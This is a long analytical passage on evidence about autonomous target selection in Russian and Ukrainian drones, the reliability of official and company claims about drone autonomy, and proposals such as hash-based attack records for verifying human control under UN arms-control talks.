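Several headlines used those words. ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* (2026) ("Fully autonomous killer drone tested in Ukraine") reports that the computer, not a person, decided to strike the petrol station. But according to the investigators, people chose the petrol station and left the software to choose what to hit once the drone arrived.

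The case resembles the earlier refinery example. One petrol station seems specific enough to count as a target that people had determined, so the Molniya would not be autonomous under the June UN draft. But if each propane tank or pump counts as a separate object, the Molniya was self-targeting, because software was to choose which one it struck. The legal difference between these objects is smaller than between military and civilian aircraft at the same airfield, since the station's tanks and pumps mostly serve the same customers.

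More detail about the code could settle the classification. If the drone could attack only inside that station, its crew could have listed the possible targets from a satellite picture. If it could attack a propane tank anywhere near its route, the possible targets would also have included tanks behind restaurants and houses that nobody on the crew had seen. It also matters what the drone would have done if it had reached the station and recognized nothing. Investigators who can read the code should be able to answer both questions, and publishing the answers would be more useful than publishing more photographs of the board.

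Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the Molniya as a preprogrammed tool that its developers had trained in simulation to hunt specific objects. This description is probably more accurate than "fully autonomous". Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting. If the account of the code is right, her claim can be true however one classifies the aim point.

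The label also shifts attention away from the people who made the most important decision. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action, for example by fuelling army vehicles. Whoever sent the drone had to judge before launch whether this one did, and the drone's onboard software was not used to make that judgement.

The drone that killed the three people crashed because it didn't get around a building. As far as anyone knows, a wrong choice of target didn't cause the deaths. A drone flying to fixed coordinates by camera could have crashed the same way, though a pilot with a working video link would probably have seen the wall.

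### The same computer in a missile

On 12 August 2026 the DIU announced that it had found a Jetson Orin module in the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. The DIU's *War&Sanctions* (2026) states only that the module "may indicate" the use of artificial intelligence in the missile.

The announcement doesn't describe any stored pictures, target classes or code. A Jetson could match the camera's view to a map, as the much older computer in the Tomahawk did, or help the missile hit a particular part of a building whose coordinates people had entered. It could also search for a mobile target such as an air-defence launcher, or just process video. The board would look the same in every case. It shows only that the S-71M contains a computer able to run recognition software, yet Militarnyi's headline groups the missile with the Molniya among "AI-powered" weapons.

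The same announcement covered a passive radar seeker from a Geran-2 drone. The DIU says Russia has begun fitting such seekers to detect and attack Ukrainian radars and air-defence systems. A passive seeker detects the target's radar signals without emitting any of its own. Because it has few other uses, it is much stronger evidence of a drone's purpose than a general-purpose computer is.

### Does a missing AI chip rule out autonomy?

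Kallenborn and Plichta argue for forensics partly because traditional arms control is poorly suited to autonomous weapons. Inspectors can look for the centrifuges that a nuclear programme needs, but autonomy is mostly software, and sometimes just a setting. In a shorter essay that draws on their joint article, Kallenborn therefore proposes checking how armies use autonomous weapons instead of trying to control who makes them. Drones are well suited to this because armies lose so many. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million, and investigators can examine any that crash within their reach.

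He also proposes that a chip designed for AI is not conclusive evidence of an autonomous weapon, since a pilot may still choose the targets, but that the absence of such a chip would be "strong evidence that the system lacks autonomous capabilities". If this were true, investigators could rule out autonomy in many drones without reading any code.

The first half is right, as the V2U shows, but the second half is doubtful because a tracker needs little computing power. Suppose a tracker compares a patch of 32 by 32 pixels with 1,600 nearby positions in each new frame. That takes about 1.6 million pixel comparisons per frame, or 41 million a second at 25 frames per second. The processor in a cheap hobby computer performs more than a billion simple operations a second. So a drone can steer itself into a truck marked as its target without any AI chip.

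Kallenborn could correctly answer that a tracker doesn't choose its target, but choosing one doesn't always require an AI chip either. The camera in the earlier search example, 200 metres up, covers about 170 metres of ground along its path if the picture has the usual 4:3 shape. At the V2U's cruising speed, a parked truck stays in view for about ten seconds. Even a processor that can run a small detector only once a second could run it about ten times while the truck is in view. With a special chip, the drone could use a larger model and fly faster, and would probably make fewer mistakes.

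Other self-targeting weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, the Harpy and a Geran-2 with a radar seeker, rely on radar signals rather than image recognition. Kallenborn cites hobbyists who built paintball turrets that aim and fire on their own as proof that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. These turrets also count against his asymmetry, because a turret that shoots at anything that moves needs very little computing.

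The missing chip is therefore fair evidence that a fast drone can't use a camera to tell many kinds of object apart. A missing sensor would be much stronger evidence. If a drone has no camera, radar seeker or other sensor that could detect objects outside it, its software can't choose one to attack, however good its processor is. This is how we can tell that the basic Shahed, which flies to coordinates by satellite navigation, doesn't choose its own targets.

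Kallenborn makes a similar claim about radio links, that a drone unable to receive remote input very probably operated autonomously. This is right if "autonomously" includes flying to preset coordinates, but to show that the drone chose a target, an investigator also needs evidence from the sensor and the code.

### Why most wrecks will prove less

The Zaporizhzhia investigators were lucky that they could read the memory. Kallenborn warns that military drones may have strong encryption, and that examiners lack the reference copies of software that exist for many commercial models. If the memory had been encrypted, the investigators would have found only a camera, a computer and no antennas, as they would in a drone that uses its camera only to navigate. Test drones may be less well protected than finished weapons. Russian developers now know from newspapers that Ukraine has read their code,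 and Nvidia's software for the Jetson can already encrypt the computer's storage.

A successful attack destroys much of the evidence, even without the self-destruct devices that Kallenborn expects on some drones. Drones recovered intact are mostly ones that crashed, ran out of power or didn't explode. They can show how a type of drone works, but they are a poor sample for estimating how many of an army's attacks are self-targeting.

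The side that was attacked normally collects the wreckage, and it has an interest in what people conclude from it. The DIU ended its announcement about the S-71M by calling for stronger sanctions pressure. That is no reason to think it planted the board, and a manufacturer can check a photograph of hardware. Code is harder to check because someone can edit it without leaving a visible trace, and the drone carries no secure record of the attack to compare it with. Ukraine could address this doubt by letting an outside laboratory copy the memory of an unopened dud. Russia likewise collects the wreckage where it controls the ground. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former Ukrainian defence minister, says Ukraine is testing drones in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets, and Russian investigators will recover most of what crashes there.

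Even readable code from an undamaged drone is better evidence of what its software could do than of what it did. The difference is small for a Molniya with no link to a pilot, because nobody could have taken over after launch. It is much larger for a V2U, which could have the same target classes in its memory even if a pilot chose every target over the mobile phone network.

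## How far can official and company claims be trusted?

Few people outside the two armies read the code from a crashed drone. Most public knowledge of drone autonomy comes instead from companies that sell drones, armies that fly them, and officials of the countries they attack. Many of these sources benefit if people overestimate a drone's software, and some benefit if people underestimate it.

### Who gains from a bigger or a smaller claim

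Companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate autonomy because it can help them sell weapons. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) quotes a remark from a British parliamentary inquiry that weapon makers may "play up the sophistication and autonomy of their products in marketing" and play them down at the United Nations. After the reports from Libya, STM said its AI was mostly for navigation, but it now advertises "fully autonomous" Kargu strikes.

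Advertisements often mislead without being false. The Israeli company Elbit calls its SkyStriker munition "fully autonomous", then adds that it strikes "operator-designated targets". Israel Aerospace Industries uses the same phrase for its Harpy, which does attack radars that no operator has designated. The phrase has no agreed standard, so it is hard to prove either company wrong.

Numbers can mislead in the same way. Merlin Hipp of Lancelot Systems told Euromaidan Press that his company's model identified Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty, and showed pictures of vehicles labelled with percentages. Those percentages appear to be the model's own confidence scores. To learn how often the model is right, a buyer would need a count of its correct and incorrect labels on pictures that were not used to train it. Start-ups also want to impress investors, which is a reason to be cautious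 about figures from sales material, such as Perennial Autonomy's count of Bumblebee flights.

A government under attack has reasons to make the enemy's weapons sound advanced. Doing so strengthens the case for military aid and for sanctions on the parts' suppliers, and it may also help explain why the country's jammers failed.

Governments that own such weapons often have the opposite incentive. Pressure from civil society has made autonomous weapons politically sensitive, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. A government can play down its weapons' autonomy without lying by choosing a demanding definition of "autonomous". In 2017 the British military reserved the word for a system "capable of understanding a higher-level of intent and direction". A government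 using that definition could buy the Harpy and truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons.

Some companies also play down their products' autonomy. DefendTex, the Australian maker of the Drone 40, has said that its systems "will never be autonomous", yet Bode and Watts list the Drone 40 among the munitions that apparently have target recognition software. Both can be true, because the company was promising that a person would approve each attack, which doesn't rule out software that finds targets.

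### The "digital predator"

In the summer of 2025 the Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov wrote on LinkedIn that MS001, the camera-equipped Geran-2, was "an autonomous combat platform that sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". According to Tom's Hardware, he said that the drone picks the most valuable target, follows it if it manoeuvres, and operates in coordinated groups.

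| Part | What Klochkov said it was for | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson Orin | Machine learning, video processing, object recognition | Visual navigation, or following a target that a person marked |
| Thermal imager | Seeing at night and in poor visibility | A remote pilot would need one too |
| Nasir satellite receiver and special antenna | Navigation that resists false signals | Flying to fixed coordinates |
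| Reconfigurable (FPGA) chips | "Onboard adaptive logic" | Signal processing, which Chinese chips did in earlier versions |
| Radio modem | Telemetry and communication within a swarm | Sending video to a pilot and receiving commands |

The modem casts doubt on the claim that the drone works "without external commands". RBC-Ukraine reports that it transmits video and telemetry and could let someone correct the drone's task in flight. With a camera, a video encoder and a modem, the drone had most of what a remote pilot needs. That September, Serhii Beskrestnov identified Shaheds that people could steer by camera, according to NV's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with live targeting* (2025). He added that their modems and cameras usually burn on impact, so the lack of a modem in a burnt wreck would be weak evidence that the drone never carried one.

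However, a pilot couldn't control a Geran-2 by direct radio link for the whole of a long flight. When a drone is flying at 1,000 metres, the curve of the earth blocks its signal to a ground station more than about 130 kilometres away, and Geran-2s fly much farther than that. Unless Russia had relays, software would have to control the drone for the rest of the route. The software might choose a target, but it might also just navigate.

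The DIU had already described all five parts in late June, but it drew much weaker conclusions from them. Litnarovych reports that the agency referred to "potential" AI capabilities, and that any use of AI to evade air defences remained unconfirmed. The agency, also known by its Ukrainian abbreviation HUR, lists the computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit in its database entry *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025). Nvidia sells developer kits for building prototypes, which suggests that the drone was an experiment. Klochkov himself said that Russia was still testing it.

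Telegram channels had interpreted the same hardware differently. One said the Jetson was used for terminal targeting, like "a self-guiding warhead", UNITED24 Media reported. Others said AI let the drone identify targets by itself, including vehicle engines, generators and people, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *New Shahed drone with AI thermal targeting discovered in Ukraine* (2025). Klochkov said it also ranked targets by value. A few lines of code could do that, but a parts list can't show that the code exists.

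Klochkov may have seen evidence that he couldn't publish. But he also seemed to want Ukraine to test and buy new weapons faster, and he ended his post by complaining of "inertia". A frightening description of the enemy's drone helped his case, whether or not he fully believed it.

### What soldiers said in 2025, and what changed in 2026

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote her March 2025 study partly because people she knew in the Ukrainian military found the press coverage unrealistic. They said "we're so far from real killer robots", she told Nover in an interview for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. They also thought it was good that people believed Ukraine was so advanced, which may explain why few of them corrected the articles.

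Bondar said units could already have combined target recognition with autonomous flight but didn't trust the result. In one case, software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the soldiers concluded that a person had to confirm each target. She described this rule as a safety measure more than an ethical one.

Early in 2026, Euromaidan Press still concluded, after more than a dozen interviews, that no weapon could navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. One interviewee, "Walrus", who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, disagreed in part, saying that both sides had the capability but didn't use it widely.

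Bondar revised her view of the war that April. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, she judged that with the V2U, Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile-phone networks. Those from October and November had neither a modem nor any other link to an operator. They reportedly ran YOLOv5, a later version of the detector Joseph Redmon created. If the drones had a working detector and no link, software almost certainly chose their targets.

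Other parts of the CSIS case are weaker. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones. But V2Us still carried modems in the following two months, so a person watching the video could have redirected them. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognize one another by markings painted on their wings, but says it inferred this from photographs. The analysis of the wreckage comes from Ukrainian specialists, who, like Klochkov when he described MS001, are not neutral.

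Kokhanovskyy's account of the "Terminator" test came out in June, and the Zaporizhzhia findings followed in August. By then, press reports, at least about Russian drones, were much closer to actual developments than Bondar's contacts had found them. Headlines still claimed too much. Several writers, including Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, called the Zaporizhzhia drone "fully autonomous".

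### Surveys of autonomous functions

To avoid relying on single claims, Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded what each system's software did, who used the system and whether it was finished for their SIPRI study. They covered 12 countries and drew on company websites, press releases, defence publications, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system and colour-coded the information by reliability. Looking for three sources is sensible, but three news articles may not be independent, since they may all repeat the same brochure.

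By April 2017 their dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 were armed. In 154 of them, software supported some part of targeting.

| What the software did | Systems |
|---|---|
| Helped an operator, who decided whether to attack | 50 |
| Could attack without a person | 49 |
| Helped an operator, but unclear whether it could also attack alone | 31 |
| Not broken down here | 24 |

After a year of work, the researchers couldn't say whether 31 systems, a fifth of the total, could attack without human involvement. Most of those were air defence systems. Loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons they knew could find and attack targets alone.

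*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), a survey by Stop Killer Robots, described ten weapons of various kinds. Bode and Watts looked more closely at loitering munitions, studying 24 from companies in ten states. Each entry in their database, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), has separate headings for autonomous attack, human control over targeting and autonomous flight. They wrote "No Data Available" where they found nothing.

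All 24 munitions appeared to have some automatic navigation. Makers advertised most of them as keeping a human in the loop, and at least eight apparently came with software that recognized targets or other objects. Bode and Watts could not verify these claims. They also warn that an army's rules of engagement may forbid soldiers to use some of a weapon's functions.

They used material from manufacturers and defence ministries first whenever they could, because news reports can be wrong or deliberately planted. That reduces one kind of error but makes the catalogue largely a record of what sellers and buyers say. It is good evidence of what the industry thinks customers want but weaker evidence of what the weapons do. They also left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because they had too little data on its automation, so the catalogue would not have helped anyone judge Klochkov's claim.

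No catalogue of similar size seems to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is the April 2026 CSIS study, which covers only four Russian cases but checks claims against other evidence. For the study, Bondar followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts on the Russian military.

One of her cases is Kronshtadt, a Russian company that has promoted drone swarms since 2021. Ukrainian specialists who examined its Orion drones found no advanced onboard computer, and soldiers told CSIS they had not seen its swarms in use. In 2023 the company announced it would develop swarm software with a partner, which suggests that its own software had not worked. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

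Zala reported that its Lancet drones had hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, which might suggest very good automatic guidance. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage thought the flight path looked more like a person was steering. A Lancet operator made a smaller, more believable claim that he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software Zala advertises for civilian drones that inspect energy sites and look for fires.

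### How to weigh a claim

Readers can start by asking which function a claim is about. Lundgren and Wood apply this test to definitions, but it also works for press releases. The Lancet operator's remark is specific enough because it is about the final approach. A claim that a drone "decides" could refer to a turn, a target or an entire attack, so nobody can check it until the speaker says which.

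It also helps to ask what the speaker wanted the audience to do. The Ukrainian officer who admitted that his side's AI missed tanks gained nothing obvious by it, which makes him more credible than a salesman. But a claim that seems to go against the speaker's interest may still serve it. For example, a general who praises an enemy drone may be asking for a bigger budget.

A claim is best supported by an object that someone outside the speaker's side has examined. Nvidia's confirmation about the boards in the Molniya drones is stronger evidence than another official's agreement. A claim should also fit how the army uses the weapon. Russia readily sends half-finished systems into combat, so if Kronshtadt's swarms worked, someone would probably have seen one by now.

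| Claim | Names the function? | Against the speaker's interest? | Have outsiders examined the object? | Fits known use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS001 "decides, and strikes" (Klochkov) | Partly | No | No, and the DIU published parts but no code | Unclear, since pilots steer some Shaheds |
| Kronshtadt's drones can swarm (the company) | Yes | No | Ukrainians found no advanced computer in its Orion | No |
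| "Ira" finishes the attack (Lancet operator) | Yes | No | Not the software | Yes |
| AI misses tanks that pilots see (Ukrainian officer) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, since pilots still choose most targets |
| Later V2Us choose their own targets (CSIS) | Yes | No, since the evidence is Ukrainian | No, only Ukrainian specialists | Yes, since these drones have no link |

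## Could a state prove that a human made the decision?

When a UN panel wrote that autonomous weapons had hunted retreating troops in Libya, Turkey could deny it but offered nothing that an outsider could check. An honest government needs a way to support such a denial with evidence its critics can test. Arms control treaties have often relied on inspectors who visit bases and factories before anyone uses a weapon, but that method fails for self-targeting drones.

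### Why inspection before use fails

Suppose inspectors find 200 quadcopters in a hangar, each with a camera, a radio and an edge computer. Depending on the software version, the drones either wait for a pilot to mark a target or look for targets themselves. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, treats this as the central problem, because the same aircraft can operate either way and only the control software differs.

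Inspectors could in principle read the software, but Altmann, a retired physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, expects armed forces to reject that as much too intrusive. Ukrainian companies already encrypt their programs to stop Russia copying them. Reading the code would also prove little, because an army could load a different version after the inspectors left. Bumblebee crews already download new software routinely.

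In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that advised Congress and the president, concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". As Altmann points out, the commission also recommended looking for technical ways to verify future agreements. Its conclusion is fair for inspections before a weapon is used, but it doesn't rule out checking an attack afterwards.

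Altmann writes that officials have sometimes called a treaty unverifiable to avoid arguing openly against arms control. Verification was a major issue in 1999, when the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published studies of the technical questions in 2002 and 2012, and the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty.

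### Keeping a record of every attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes checking attacks instead of weapons. Under the proposed treaty, a person would have to choose each target and order each attack. A supervisor who could only interrupt an attack would not meet this requirement. Each state would keep recordings of its own attacks, and an international inspectorate would hold a short code for each recording.

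The code is a cryptographic hash, a string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. One common method, SHA-256, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters beginning d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, the string begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make a second file with the same string. A state can therefore hand over the code for a video without revealing the video, but it can't later substitute a different video.

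The scheme has six steps.

1. The pilot's console records the video that the pilot sees, a view of the pilot's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the identities of the pilot and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device on the console calculates a hash of this recording and adds the time of the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.
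3. A glass box on the weapon detects the shot or the bomb release. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. The console sends its code to the weapon over the radio link. If the weapon's glass box has the code, the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors visit from time to time, check the glass boxes and copy the codes.
6. Later, the inspectors ask for the recordings of certain attacks, calculate the hashes again and compare them with the codes they hold.

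Altmann adds that inspectors could pick attacks at random or respond to a specific doubt, such as a reaction that seemed too fast for a person. They would wait until the recording no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps months but probably not much more than a year. He rejects live monitoring because it could interfere with operations and leak useful information to the enemy.

The scheme needs little storage. A one-minute recording of two video streams, each at 5 megabits a second, takes up 75 megabytes. Recordings of a million attacks would fill 75 terabytes, or about four large hard disks, and their codes would fit on the cheapest memory stick. Altmann says that armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks, and that the extra cost would be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is more obviously true of a large military drone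 than of a $500 FPV drone flown from a cellar, but a camera pointed at the pilot's hands is still cheap.

### One imagined attack

Suppose a crew flies a reusable drone over a road and drops a bomb on a truck. Eight months later, people in a nearby village say that the truck belonged to a farmer and that software chose it as the target.

| When | What happens | What the scheme stores |
|---|---|---|
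| 3 March, 14:06:10.0 | The pilot marks the truck on the screen | The console records the picture, the pilot's hands and the command |
| 14:06:31.0 | The pilot orders the drop | The console's glass box stores the time and a hash of the recording |
| 14:06:31.3 | The bomb leaves the drone | The drone's glass box stores the time and a hash of the drone's data |
| 14:06:32.0 | The console's code reaches the drone | The drone's glass box stores the code |
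| 20 April | Inspectors visit the base | The inspectorate copies the codes from both boxes |
| November | The village complains | The state hands over the recordings, and inspectors recalculate the hashes |

If the hashes match, the inspectors can watch what the pilot watched and see the pilot's hand mark the truck 21 seconds before the pilot orders the drop. If someone has edited the video to hide hay bales in the back of the truck, the hashes won't match. If the software dropped the bomb and a soldier pressed the button afterwards to hide this, the console's recorded time will be later than the drone's.

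That last check depends on accurate clocks, because only 0.3 seconds separate the order from the drop. A cheap quartz clock can drift by almost a second a day, enough to make the drop appear to come before the order even when the order came first. If the crew sets both clocks just before a half-hour flight, the drift is only about 0.02 seconds.

The recording could also hurt the state that produces it. Footage showing that a pilot, not the software, made the decision might also show the pilot bombing an obvious farm truck, which could be evidence of a war crime. Gubrud and Altmann would let a state reveal selected details of an attack, so a government might well release those that show human control and leave out signs that the truck was civilian, such as the hay. Inspectors would need to see the target as well as the pilot's click to know what the pilot attacked.

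### False and missing records

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed a recording since the glass box processed it, but not that the recording was genuine. An army could let a drone choose its own target, feed the console a prepared video, have a soldier tap the screen, and lodge a valid hash for the fake.

The scheme makes forgery harder because the army would have to produce the fake at the time of the attack, before it knows which attacks the inspectors will ask about. Each fake would also have to agree with evidence the army doesn't control, such as a bystander's phone video or the wreckage. Gubrud and Altmann claim only that the evidence would be difficult to forge, and forging it has become easier now that software can generate realistic video.

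The early deadline also depends on the seals. In the example, the codes stayed at the base for almost seven weeks before inspectors copied them. An army that could open a glass box without leaving a trace would have had that long to replace a code. Altmann later suggested that control stations could send their codes to a national server, from which the inspectorate would download them over a secure connection. Daily downloads would cut the time to a day and save inspectors from visiting thousands of crews near the front.

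Missing records are a bigger weakness, because a random check can't include an attack that the army never recorded. Random checks do work well on recorded attacks. If 1 per cent of the records were visibly faulty, a random sample of 300 would include at least one faulty record about 95 per cent of the time.

Gubrud and Altmann propose registering every remotely operated weapon with the inspectorate, so that inspectors know which weapons should have records. That is feasible for a few hundred large drones, but at Ukraine's 2024 production rate it would have meant registering about 5,500 drones a day. Most small drones are also lost for ordinary reasons. Suppose an army launches 100,000 one-way drones and reports that 70,000 crashed or lost contact without attacking anything. If 1,000 of those had found and attacked targets on their own, the true loss rate would be 69 per cent instead of 70,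 and no inspector could tell the difference from the totals.

Outside evidence could expose some of these attacks. If the other side produced a wreck with a date and place, the inspectorate could ask for the matching code, and the state would have to provide it or explain why it was missing. Altmann would also have the inspectorate collect witness accounts and search the internet. He acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

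The scheme is therefore much better at supporting a true claim than at exposing a false one. A state that keeps good records can show that a person chose a particular target, which also protects it from false accusations, but it can't show in the same way that none of its drones ever chose a target on its own.

### One-way drones and lost links

An FPV drone destroys any recorder it carries. Altmann proposes that a one-way drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station calculate both hashes. This saves the data but removes an independent check, because a dishonest crew would have everything in the same room instead of having to tamper with two devices kilometres apart, as in the original scheme. Altmann lists rules for weapons that destroy themselves among the problems that still need work.

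Jamming makes the problem worse. Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a tank from 500 metres away, 20 seconds before impact. If a jammer cuts the link when the drone is 300 metres from the tank, the console records the first eight seconds after the lock but not the last 12.

Under Gubrud and Altmann's rule, the lock-on could count as both the choice of target and the order to attack, and the console could send its code to the drone at that moment instead of after the strike. But the recording still can't show that the drone hit the tank. The console would have the same recording if the tracker had slipped onto a wall, or if the software had dropped the tank when the link failed and picked something with a higher score.

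A second drone that filmed the strike could fill the gap, and reconnaissance drones often do watch attacks. A treaty could also limit the time between lock-on and impact. A 20-second limit would allow the attack in the example but rule out locking on from 2,000 metres, as NORDA's later modules can, because the drone would need 80 seconds to arrive. Armies would probably resist such a limit, because they lock on early to counter jamming.

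Drones on fibre-optic cables would be the easiest one-way weapons to verify, because the console can record the whole attack. A drone with no link would be the hardest, since its crew could record only the instructions it received before launch.

### When is a click a decision?

Even a complete and truthful recording may show only that somebody pressed a button. Gubrud and Altmann raised this problem with the word "select" in the American directive. They asked whether the operator must move a cursor over the target, or whether saying "Go" is enough when the software offers only one target.

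They would set a much stricter standard. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to choose the target and another to attack it. The commander would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the software's assessment. Without that information, the commander would have to hold fire.

The recordings could help inspectors apply such a standard, because they show what the pilot saw and how long the pilot looked at it. If a pilot approved 200 of the software's proposals in a row, usually in under a second, inspectors could reasonably conclude that the software was making the choices. If another pilot averaged 20 seconds per proposal and rejected a quarter of them, the pilot was probably making the choices.

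Speed alone could mislead, though, because a pilot may click at once after a reconnaissance drone has watched the vehicle for ten minutes. Gubrud and Altmann's main record begins immediately before the choice of target, so it might leave out the best evidence of careful judgement. To include that evidence, a state would also have to store the reconnaissance video and the crew's messages and eventually show them to outsiders, which would reveal far more about how its army finds targets.

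The standard would also rule out some attacks. A commander with only a cheap drone's seven-pixel view of a distant vehicle could not attack it, even if the software classified it as a tank with high confidence. Many armies at war would refuse to give up such attacks, and a treaty that permitted them would have to accept some reliance on the software.

### Rules that need less proof

Other rules would depend less on a state's own records. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, because inspectors can see bomb bays, weapon mounts and guns. But he also thinks it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries already own armed drones. The war in Ukraine has made verification harder still, because soldiers can arm ordinary consumer drones at the front, so inspectors could search every warehouse and find only unarmed drones with cameras.

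A narrower rule could require every attack drone to carry a radio or cable that lets a pilot control it. Investigators could check this from wreckage, as they did with the Molniyas that had no control antennas. The rule would ban drones that can only act alone, but it would allow one whose software chooses targets while the pilot watches or does something else. It would also ban a simple drone that flies to fixed coordinates, unless the treaty made an exception.

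Many governments prefer what the working paper *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025) calls a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. Campaigners want the ban to cover autonomous weapons that target people. An observer can see whether a drone hit a soldier or a tank, but a dead soldier isn't enough to show that anyone broke the rule, because pilots also attack soldiers with FPV drones every day. Investigators would still have to show that software, not a pilot, chose the target.

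The same difficulty affects any rule that applies only to self-targeting drones. Limits on time and area are more promising, because a state could file them in advance. The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft by the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, includes limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. It would also confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter.

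Hashes could let inspectors check such limits. Before launching a self-targeting drone, a crew could send the inspectorate a hash of its settings, including the search area, target classes and time limit. If the drone then hit something outside the area, the crew couldn't redraw the area afterwards to include the impact site. The inspectors would need to know only where the drone hit and which drone it was. They would also have to stop crews from submitting hashes of several sets of settings for one flight and later revealing the set that suited them best.

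| Rule | What outsiders could check | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| No armed uncrewed vehicles | Weapon mounts and bomb bays | Consumer drones that soldiers arm later |
| A control link on every attack drone | Wreckage | Software that chooses despite the link |
| No self-targeting attacks on people | The victims, and target classes in readable code | Who chose a particular victim |
| Limits on time and area | The time and place of a strike, against settings lodged beforehand | A wrong choice inside the area |
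| A person chooses every target | The state's recordings | False or missing recordings |

A rule can also work without formal checks. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although those agreements have no compliance measures. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because armies lose little by giving up blinding lasers, while a drone that can attack despite jamming might decide a battle.

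They also argue that an army would struggle to hide the large-scale testing that a powerful autonomous weapon needs. Small trials are easier to hide. Ukraine's reported "Terminator" test, for example, stayed out of the news for about two years.

### What the UN talks have produced

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate rules for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The convention's expert group will instead work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide later whether to make it binding.

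Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the last night of the talks, the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone from the text.

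The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots, which counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, said the result would delay the bans it wants. Both views are defensible, because the group now has a mandate to produce a text, but Russia or the United States can still keep that text from becoming law.

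On 4 September, the expert group had agreed on a set of elements for an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes them as a sufficient basis for negotiations, although they did not reflect all the progress that states had made. The elements include very little on verification. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, the chair listed a definition, the existing law of war, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility, but no inspectorate or outside check.

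The December 2025 draft is more detailed, and it leaves checking to each state. Governments "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war. They should also review the legality of new weapons, but sharing information about how they do so would be voluntary. An army could meet all these terms by investigating itself and keeping the results secret.

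The closest thing to Gubrud and Altmann's records is a requirement for "traceability", a word that drafters had removed by December 2025. Human Rights Watch's *statement to ccw gge consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked them to restore the old wording, which required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on the day before the group's agreement, shows that the draft under discussion again included traceability, but not explainability.

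In the same debate, an observer from Nottingham University proposed defining traceability as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors". A binding rule with that definition could require armies to keep something like the console recording. The rule still wouldn't require them to give anyone a hash of the recording, so outsiders couldn't tell whether an army had changed it before presenting it.

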